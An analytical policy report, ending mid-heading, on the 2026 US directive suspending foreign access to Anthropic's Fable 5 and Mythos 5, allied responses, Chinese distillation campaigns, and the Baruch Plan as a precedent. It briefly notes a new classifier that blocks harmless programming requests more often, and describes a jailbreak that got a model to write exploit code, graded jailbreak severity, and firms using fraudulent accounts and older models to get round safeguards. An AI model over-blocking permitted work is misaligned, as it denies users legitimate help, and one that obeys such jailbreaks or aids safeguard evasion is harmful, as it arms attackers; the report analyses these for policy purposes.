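Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the government had overreacted to a minor jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. The company described this one as little more than asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its faults. Officials had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic thought that no developer could yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

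The company later published more detail in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It distinguishes three grades of jailbreak by what they unlock:

- A minor one gets the model to do something that is probably harmless but that the safeguards block as a precaution.
- A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour.
- A universal one unlocks a whole class of them.

Anthropic graded Amazon's finding as minor. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the demonstration code.

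One of those models was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If the test was sound, Chinese intelligence officers who wanted the abilities in Amazon's report could already get them from a Chinese model. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted, although it says that government researchers at CAISI tested its safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

The government's worry is easier to understand if officials saw the flaw as a warning. Only safeguards keep an ordinary Fable customer from using the full abilities of Mythos, and a more serious jailbreak could have given those abilities to a foreign intelligence service that had only an account. That risk is a reason to test the safeguards harder and perhaps to delay a release, but it does not explain why a licence should depend on the user's nationality, since an American criminal could use a jailbreak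 just as well.

### Why Americans lost access too

The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because it had to comply immediately and had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned business customers that checking who logged in might not be enough. Companies build such models into internal tools and automated agents, and a foreign employee or contractor might use these without opening an account with Anthropic. A licence rule based on nationality is therefore much harder to apply to a hosted model than to physical goods.

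Some partners could still use Mythos Preview, the older model from April, which the order did not name. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos still had access, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had lost it. Partners that kept the older model had a useful tool for defence, while those relying on the newer model had nothing comparable.

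More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, pointed out that the administration favoured selling advanced AI chips to China while barring Britain from America's best models. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected the order to help China, the country Washington most wanted to stay ahead of, by persuading many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go home.

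Others blamed Anthropic. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that a company that kept describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. He added that earlier restrictions on software exports, such as the 1990s limits on strong encryption, had generally failed. Encryption software was harder to control, though, because users could copy it and pass it on, while the US government could cut off foreign users of Fable 5 within hours.

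### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day for the next two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed the company to supply Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners" that included US government agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* (Reuters, 2026) cites a source who said that more than 100 companies and institutions had access to Mythos 5, including many of the largest American firms.

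The second letter based access on where people worked rather than their nationality. Anthropic could now supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the listed organisations "and their foreign national employees", and to its own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The approved organisations were all American, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. An Indian engineer at an approved American bank could therefore use the model, but the cyber defence agency of a close ally could not. The new rule was easier to enforce than one based on nationality, because an organisation can control its own accounts. It also made access a favour from Washington to named institutions, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

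OpenAI was also affected. On the same day, it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners and delayed a full public launch at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite optimal. A foreign government that wanted to avoid depending on Anthropic therefore could not simply turn to the next-best American supplier.

Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. His letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the US government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick could restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. On the same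 day, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. When it blocks a request, an older and less capable model answers instead. The product that customers abroad regained was therefore slightly more restricted than before.

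Anthropic also made promises that gave the US government a larger role in later releases. It promised to give US officials early access to models that were more capable in areas relevant to national security, provide staff and computing power for testing them, and quickly report serious jailbreaks. Anthropic made no such promises to allied governments, although they would face many of the same attacks if a safeguard failed.

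Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which could give foreign customers a better idea of what to expect. The scale would measure how much a technique adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs, and how easily someone could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. A government that accepted the scale would find it harder to justify a shutdown over a minor flaw, but Washington is not obliged to accept it.

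### When foreigners could use the models again

Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Foreign organisations no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 after 30 June, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over when its international Glasswing partners could have the model. Anthropic's list of Mythos announcements mentions restored access for US organisations but not for foreign ones. The next version, Mythos 5.1, was available only to US organisations in September, according to mythos.one's unofficial guide, *How to Use Claude Mythos*. By the end of the year Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.2 to "vetted organizations", a phrase that leaves it unclear whether foreign organisations were eligible.

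Anthropic's own figures suggest that an ally that gets each Mythos version a few months late would be defending itself with a noticeably weaker tool. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3 percent. On another cybersecurity test, the scores were 76.3 and 61.7 percent.

Foreign users also expose some of their data to Anthropic, which by default keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. For a foreign ministry, that data could include a list of weaknesses in its own network. Anthropic plans a system that would keep such data on the customer's own infrastructure and run automated checks there.

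### What other governments wanted

The order unsettled American allies more than the original restriction had, because it took away access they already had or had expected to get. European officials and others told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. But they were asking for different things, some more realistic than others.

Canada's case was the most abrupt, because Anthropic had admitted it to the Mythos programme only days or weeks before the order. According to The State of AI, Prime Minister Mark Carney cited the episode before the June G7 meeting as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology. Commentators in Canada concluded that middle powers needed guaranteed access to foreign frontier models. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call", though his company would gain if Canadians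 bought their AI at home.

An ally would find it hard to obtain a guarantee. Lutnick's letters reserved his right to reimpose the controls, and Washington could make an ally a firmer promise only by giving up some of that freedom. Even then, the ally would still face the commitment problem, though in a milder form, because it has less to fear from a broken promise than a rival does.

Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers described Washington's ability to end access as a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. European officials had called for "AI sovereignty" before, and the order strengthened their argument. But ENISA and similar agencies needed a replacement for Mythos that summer, and building one would take years and a great deal of computing power.

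Britain had better access than most countries before June, but the order made no exception for it. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, in an effort that took thousands of hours across all participants. Such testing gives a government early knowledge of what a model can do, but it did not prevent Britain from losing use of the model three days after its release.

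The G7 meeting in Evian-les-Bains, France, gave allies a chance to press their case in person, as Lutnick and Amodei were due to attend. The partial release about ten days later still went only to American organisations. Foreign users regained access to Fable 5 in July because Anthropic had satisfied the Commerce Department.

Singapore's response was the calmest. An opposition member of parliament, Kenneth Tiong, asked the government whether the country needed continued access to frontier AI, how it would secure that access against further American restrictions, and how far behind the frontier would be acceptable. In a written reply on 7 July, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) said that frontier models help with particular tasks, such as advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these make up a small share of the demand for AI. It said capable models were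 already available for most other work. The ministry expected export controls and geopolitics to keep affecting access, and thought Singapore should be "realistic" about that.

The ministry's strategy was to use several suppliers and to argue for an open AI ecosystem in international meetings. It did not say how large a lag it would accept. Using several suppliers is cheap and protects against a dispute between Washington and a single company. That approach would have helped less in late June, when Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models were both restricted, unless some suppliers were outside the United States. The reply is least convincing on cybersecurity, where a country may need to be as well equipped as its attackers. Singapore may be able to accept that risk because it does not regard the United States as a likely attacker.

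In Japan, a company acted first. By 27 June, the Tokyo firm Sakana AI had launched a model that it presented as an alternative to Anthropic's, according to Constantin (2026), in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*. Sakana must have begun the work before the ban, because 18 days is far too short to build a frontier model from scratch, but the ban helped it find customers.

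### Concern in Beijing

Chinese officials had more reason to worry than any ally did. In early August, Bloomberg reported that the officials feared the United States could use Mythos and similar models as offensive weapons, citing people familiar with their thinking. They also questioned why Anthropic denied China the use of its systems for "normal purposes", according to OODAloop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*. This complaint makes it more likely that Beijing wanted access in April, but it does not prove that Beijing sent the request in Singapore.

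Giving China ordinary access to Mythos would address the complaint about exclusion but do less to reduce the fear of attack. Chinese engineers could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems, which would make an American attack harder, but the American government could still use it for offence. A version with Fable's safeguards would help Chinese engineers even less, because those safeguards block much of the work of finding vulnerabilities, including purely defensive work.

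Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, notes that Chinese officials were privately anxious about one closed model they could not get, although China had spent the past year promoting cheap, open AI to the world and presenting itself as the country that shares the technology. The two positions are compatible, since a government without the strongest model has good reason to argue that everyone should share.

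Beijing was also considering a list of countermeasures, according to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*, but it wanted to keep relations fairly friendly before Xi Jinping's planned visit to the United States on 24 September. American officials complained that Chinese companies were using American models to train their own.

Chinese companies had begun to respond before August. In June the Beijing firm 360 Security launched a model that it offered as an alternative to Mythos, as Sakana did with its own. That month DeepSeek, which had until then relied on the personal wealth of its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, raised $7.4 billion from outside investors. Three people familiar with Liang's thinking told Yang, Liu and Osawa that the release of Mythos Preview had changed his mind about taking outside money. Anthropic had limited access to the model to give defenders time,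 but competitors also learned from the announcement what they needed to match.

A company's claim to have an alternative does not show that its product is as good. Barry estimates that open-weight models trail by six to seven months on cybersecurity. If that gap applied to a model as strong as Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would appear in October or November 2026. Epoch AI's October experiment with GLM-5.3 only partly fits that timing, because GLM-5.3 worked from published fixes, which show an attacker where to look, while Mythos Preview had been finding flaws that nobody had yet reported.

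## What can a state do when it is refused access?

A state that cannot use a rival's best model can lawfully build its own, pool resources with other states, or run an open-weight model from another supplier. It can also copy the refused model by training on its answers, steal it, recruit the model's developers, obtain forbidden chips, or use its legal power over foreign companies in its territory. All of these options are less dangerous than sabotage or a preventive attack, but most produce a weaker model, months or years late.

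### Building a model alone or with other states

A national model gives a state the most independence, if the state can afford to keep up. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that a leading training run would cost about $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. The computing cluster for the 2028 run would cost more than $20 billion. These estimates are rough, and each covers only one run. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier also has to pay for failed experiments and the next generation of models.

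This memo, published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and co-written by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is about middle-sized economies that have good researchers and some computing power but cannot sustain frontier development alone. According to the memo, such a country must choose between dependency and weakness. If it adopts American or Chinese AI, the supplier's home state can take its data, restrict the service, withhold the most advanced capabilities or impose worse terms of trade. If it limits its use of foreign AI to avoid this, it falls behind economically and militarily, and the gap could widen quickly once AI speeds up AI research.

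Washington's June 2026 order showed that the fear of being cut off was reasonable. But a country can use foreign models for routine work and keep critical systems on models it runs itself, so the choice is less stark than the memo suggests. The choice is hardest to avoid in cyber defence, where the country has to keep up with its attackers.

The memo recommends that these countries build a frontier model together. They would start far behind the United States. In October 2025 the other G7 countries had computing power equal to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. The memo forecasts that five European "gigafactories" will add more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. It also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the talent available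 for the project, because it includes people who now work for American companies and might not want to leave.

According to the memo, a partnership could produce a frontier model within a few years, which is too slow for an agency that has just lost a tool it relied on. The partnership would also need chips that American companies sell, so Washington could slow it by restricting them. Washington might also tempt individual members away with good terms for hosted access. The memo doesn't settle whether members would receive the finished weights or use the model through a central host. With a central host, a member could still lose access in a dispute with its partners.

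China can get close to the frontier without partners. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

### Adopting another supplier's open-weight model

Running an open-weight model is the quickest and cheapest option. A ministry can download one today and pays only for the chips to run it. The best of these models is Chinese, so an American ally that wants to protect itself against Washington may have to rely on a Chinese model, which may carry hidden risks.

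Abecassis and colleagues warn that open weights do not guarantee long-term supply. Some licences restrict use, and Meta's licence for its Llama models barred most military applications. They also expect security agencies to press developers to stop publishing weights once open models become dangerous enough. A state that had relied on open models would then have only the versions it had already downloaded.

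The leader can do little about models that a rival's companies have already published. CEPA describes a reported White House proposal to ban Chinese open-weight models outright, which Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than twenty other companies opposed in a joint letter. By late July the administration was defending open-weight models in general while accusing Moonshot of copying, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Even an American ban would not stop a foreign government from downloading the files.

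### What distillation copies and what it misses

To distil a model without access to its weights, a developer sends it many chosen tasks, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes other uses of the stronger model, which can also write out its reasoning for the weaker model to imitate, clean training data, or grade the weaker model's attempts at a problem. The stronger model does all this work on the supplier's chips, which greatly helps a developer that is short of its own.

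A model trained on another model's outputs can come close to it on a narrow skill and remain well behind in general. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models trained on its outputs. One with 32 billion weights scored 94.3 percent on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3, but 62.1 percent on a graduate-level science test, where R1 scored 71.5. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, still scored 83.9 percent in mathematics but only 33.8 percent in science.

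Distillation works worst for long tasks that a model carries out by itself. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) explains that imitation transfers the original model's answers but not its ability to recover from mistakes. A model trained only on good work has seldom seen the situations that its own errors create. To learn to recover from them, it needs reinforcement learning, in which it improves through its own trial and error on its developer's chips.

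The copier also needs continuing access, because saved answers reflect the model that produced them and the supplier soon has a better one. When Anthropic released a new model during a copying campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Cutting off access prevents further copying but cannot undo what the copier's model has already learned.

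### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its Claude models. In September the company gave larger numbers and named more companies in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026):

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude (at least) |
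|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported in February | 13 million |
| Moonshot | Reported in February | 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | 150,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |

In June, Anthropic had told American lawmakers about 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the later count, so the two figures cannot be added. Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models'.

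This forwarding exposed Chinese secrets to an American company. Anthropic says the requests included the internal code of a large state-owned enterprise and surveillance footage from a user who probably had links to the Chinese military. A government that tolerates covert copying may therefore expose its own work to its rival.

The US government took up the companies' complaint. In an April memo, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" copying, and the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew what these companies were doing, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI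 models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies regarded distillation as the core of these companies' strategy.

OpenAI was slower to accuse Moonshot. In July its president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too early to say whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). By 30 September the company was alleging large-scale copying (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

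Kratsios made the most specific official claim in July, when he said that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable. It is also one of the weakest claims, because the public had been able to use Fable for only three days in June and about two weeks in July before K3 came out. That might be enough time for some late refinement, but not for building a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot as copying mainly from Claude Opus, a less capable line. Moonshot may well have copied a great deal from Claude, but the published evidence does not show that Fable was the main source.

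Chinese replies have mostly challenged the motive and evidence behind the accusations. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, says that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). An analysis from Fudan University argues that Washington wants to keep global access to AI on terms that suit American interests. Researchers outside China also objected that the White House had offered no evidence about K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

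Tian is right that distillation is common, and American developers use it too, but this does not answer the charge that Chinese companies used false identities to get around a ban. Anthropic has published detailed counts and says it traced some accounts to particular researchers. However, outsiders cannot check its records, and the company says the copying justifies the chip restrictions, which it has long supported.

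### How much of China's progress distillation explains

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, tried to estimate the effect of distillation in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He converted Anthropic's February figures into tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. His institute's Olmo 3 model used about 20 billion tokens in the training stage where such data would help. Lambert concluded that this much data could noticeably improve a model, but he did not consider it crucial to the Chinese companies' success. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

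The later figures make some of this out of date. DeepSeek's July traffic was about eighty times its February total. By Lambert's method, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would amount to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. But more data of the same kind may bring diminishing returns, and it does not replace a developer's own reinforcement learning.

In April, Epoch AI estimated that distillation could let a company reach similar broad abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less, though it calls its evidence patchy. For comparison, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Beren (2026) goes further in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, arguing that Chinese progress would not slow much if distillation stopped.

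CNAS, by contrast, concludes that distillation is worthwhile, because well-run companies in a fierce market would be unlikely to put so much effort into it otherwise. It admits that nobody can yet measure the gain. A proper test would train the same Chinese model twice, once with the copied data and once without, and would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Distillation probably shortens the Chinese lag and saves scarce chips, but Chinese companies must also have strong engineers and training systems of their own to use the copied data so well.

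The leader can make copying harder without stopping it, and one company's safeguards achieve little if the copier can use a less careful company's models. Anthropic now blocks suspicious requests, hides more of its models' reasoning and asks some users to prove their identity. Anthropic said Z.ai tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Z.ai then released GLM-5.3, which Anthropic said rivalled Mythos at hacking.

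Stopping the resale of access would also be difficult. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market in which students, engineers and hobbyists in China buy access to Claude for 70 to 90 percent below the official price. Some resellers sell records of their customers' conversations with Claude to AI companies. Uren thinks penalties on particular companies would work better, but Washington has hesitated to use them. In June it held back from putting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

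### Stealing weights and methods

A state that stole a model's weights would get the whole model at once, including abilities that distillation misses. It would still need chips to run the model, and would have to steal again to get the next version.

The 2024 RAND paper *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out five security levels. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. American companies have since invested heavily in protecting weights, according to CNAS, but in 2025 Miles Brundage still judged them far from ready to stop a capable state. The accusations against Chinese companies in 2026 were mainly about copying models' answers rather than stealing weights. That may be because companies have protected the weights better than Brundage feared, because copying is so much easier that few have needed to steal them,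 or because successful thefts have gone unnoticed.

Methods are harder to keep secret because employees carry them in their heads. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But rivals can also learn a lot lawfully. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. Several companies followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own within months, some using several times less computing power. Epoch AI notes that leaders also copy their followers' published ideas, so laggards aren't the only ones who benefit.

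The most serious allegation about Mythos is that China has already used it. According to Clubic's *Un groupe lié à la Chine aurait accédé au modèle IA* (2026), Semafor reported in June that Washington had restricted the model partly because it feared that a group linked to Beijing had gained access. The government has published no proof, and in September Anthropic said it had found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos and no attempts to distil it. Those findings do not rule out an intruder who looked like an approved customer. Even if the report is true, it describes access to a hosted model, which Anthropic could cut off, rather than possession of the weights.

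### Chips and researchers

A state refused access needs chips whichever model it uses. American law bars the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese companies, but Kratsios said Moonshot had acquired Blackwell servers in Thailand (Quartz, 2026). American officials were also examining whether companies had used a loophole to supply Chinese subsidiaries abroad, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. Renting computers in another country achieves much the same result without moving hardware, but the owner can end the lease.

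Smuggling chips is slow and bulky compared with copying a model's answers, and Lambert thinks getting around a ban on a hosted model is much easier than installing tens of thousands of illicit chips. The lasting alternative is to make chips at home. DeepSeek tried to train its V4 model on Huawei's chips, failed and went back to Nvidia's, which delayed the release significantly, according to Lawfare. DeepSeek does use Huawei's chips to run the finished model. In April, Epoch AI expected that China would probably not narrow the computing gap much for two or three years, but it was much less certain about the longer run.

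Recruiting researchers can bring in knowledge that no published paper contains. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and interned at Google and Meta before returning to Beijing. Liang Wenfeng built DeepSeek's team largely from people trained in China. The leader can compete for researchers by paying more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. The leader can also undermine this advantage by making foreign researchers feel unwelcome, as Gary Marcus thought the June order would.

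### A host state's power over companies on its soil

A government can seize a data centre on its territory or order the company that runs it to hand over what it holds. This could take only days, and the state would gain working chips. It would get a model's weights only if the company stored them there and had not encrypted or deleted them in time. Seizure would also do the state serious harm, because foreign companies would stop investing and the leading state could refuse to supply spare parts and more chips.

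A state's power over model weights stored on its territory is of little use to China while Anthropic keeps its services out of the country. It matters more to states that host large American data centres. A supplier can protect itself by serving its best model only from its home country, as Amazon did when it offered Mythos Preview from Virginia. The weights are then out of reach of foreign customers' governments.

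Legal compulsion is at least as useful to the leader. Washington cut off foreign access to Mythos 5 by sending a letter to one American company. It could also pressure Alibaba, which is listed in New York and does business in the United States. Abecassis and colleagues point out that whoever controls the computers can cut off a foreign user or tamper with its model. They therefore want their partnership to rely as little as possible on computing power in other countries, although better hardware security might reduce the danger.

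### When refusal increases the pressure

In a CEPA commentary, Elly Rostoum argues that refusal can only delay China, which will reach advanced AI eventually, probably within a few years. She also argues that trying to keep the technology from authoritarian governments will convince them to build it without American involvement. Her argument fits the first months after Mythos, when Liang dropped his objection to outside investors and Chinese companies hurried to offer substitutes.

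CNAS and Anthropic would reply that delay is valuable. DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei's chips shows that restrictions can delay a rival even when they push it towards self-sufficiency. CNAS also thinks AI may soon speed up AI research. If it does so sharply, even a short delay might decide the contest. If progress stays gradual, Rostoum has the better case, because the lagging state catches up with each model before the leader has gained much from it.

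Refusing access is most valuable when even a short delay could leave the refused state permanently behind. It is also most dangerous then, because a government that expects the gap to become permanent has far more reason to risk a major theft or an attack than one that expects to catch up soon.

Refusing access has less effect on distillation than it might have on theft or sabotage. American agencies trace the Chinese campaigns to 2024, long before Mythos existed, and companies copy models because it is cheap. Lawful hosted access would not remove that motive, and it would give the copier a more reliable supply of answers. Refusal seems to have prevented copying only when almost nobody could use the model, as with the tight limits on Mythos. A company that depends on selling its best model cannot keep such limits for long.

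## What happened when rivals tried to share nuclear technology?

In 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and within months its government was discussing how to hand them over to an international body. That attempt failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Later arrangements shared less but lasted longer. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agreed to do without nuclear weapons and were promised help with civilian nuclear technology. The United States also tried twice during the Cold War to share protective technology with the Soviet Union.

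### A plan for international ownership

In 1944, before the first atomic bomb was built, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project and start negotiating. Bohr thought he had persuaded Roosevelt, but according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the president mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk. That September, two leading American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up within four years.

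In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, which asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, head of a federal power agency, chaired the consultants. Their leading scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their plan became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium and the plants that could turn it into bomb material. Countries and companies could still do safer work under licence, such as running small research reactors. An inspector who found a national plant for making bomb material would not have to prove what it was for, because any such plant would break the rules. The report rejected a simpler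 scheme in which each country would run its own nuclear industry, promise not to build bombs and admit inspectors, partly because the group doubted that a job limited to policing would attract people good enough to spot a violation.

The Authority would also spread its plants around the world. The consultants admitted that no UN guard could stop a country from seizing a plant on its own territory. They relied instead on what they called a strategic balance. If one country seized the plants on its territory, its rivals could take over similar plants on theirs. As long as all the plants were in the United States, they wrote, other countries could either trust American intentions or start secret programmes.

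The Authority would take control in stages, first of raw materials, then of industrial production and finally of work on explosives. The United States would release its secrets as each stage required them. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. Neither the committee nor the consultants set a date for the United States to stop making bombs. The consultants assured American readers that their country would still be ahead if the scheme collapsed halfway.

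The consultants believed that the order and timing of these steps might decide whether other governments accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. They therefore left the schedule to the diplomats, who never agreed on one. The plan also relied on "denatured" nuclear fuel, which the consultants thought countries could use in reactors but not in bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe note that nobody can make such fuel.

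### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote their proposal. He presented his version on 14 June 1946. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a very different plan.

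| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous activities | An international authority, which owns them | An international authority, with more mining and refining left to private companies | Each country, under a ban on atomic weapons |
| First step | The authority takes control of raw materials | A survey of every country's uranium and thorium | All countries ban the bomb |
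| When the United States gives up its bombs | At a late stage, on a date to be negotiated | Once controls and punishments are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Response to violations | Other countries get a warning and have plants of their own | Swift punishment, with no veto | Penalties under national law, with the Security Council veto kept |

Baruch's best-known change was to propose that no veto should protect a country from punishment if it broke the agreement. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto sanctions, including sanctions against itself. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he argued that a country which seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, too soon for a long debate. The earlier report had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment,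 as Los Alamos National Laboratory notes.

Several American critics thought the veto hardly mattered. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, regardless of how the Security Council voted. But by then Baruch had told the American public many times that removing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

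The survey of raw materials was more important, because it would have made the Soviet Union reveal its secrets first. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States would give up little in the early stages and could leave after learning what it wanted to know. Wallace told Truman that Moscow had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Washington was asking for information on both before deciding whether to continue. If the United States then withdrew, it would still have that information, which might help it choose targets for an attack.

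### The Soviet objections

Gromyko told the Security Council in February 1947 that the American proposals were one-sided and aimed at a monopoly (UN Security Council, *Security Council Official Records*, 1947). He said they postponed the ban on atomic weapons indefinitely, because it had to wait for a huge system of controls that nobody had yet designed. In the meantime, he argued, the United States would keep making bombs and use them for political pressure. He wanted all countries to ban the weapons immediately and work out the controls afterwards.

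He also objected to who would be in charge. In March he warned that a majority in the control body might make one-sided decisions, and that the Soviet Union could not count on that majority's goodwill, according to Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*. The fear was reasonable, since America and its allies could outvote Moscow in most UN bodies in 1947. An authority that owned mines and power plants would also have had a say in how the Soviet economy developed.

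Moscow made two small concessions. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, uses cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to show that Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection in November 1946. Gromyko later accepted that inspectors could take some decisions by majority vote, as long as the veto still applied to sanctions. Neither concession addressed the order of steps. At the end of December, the UN commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped the plan from going further.

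Both governments faced the commitment problem, and each had proposed that the other take the first irreversible step. If the United States destroyed its bombs first, it would have to trust a closed country not to build any. If the Soviet Union opened its territory first, it would expose its weaknesses to a country that still had the bomb.

### Whether any terms could have succeeded

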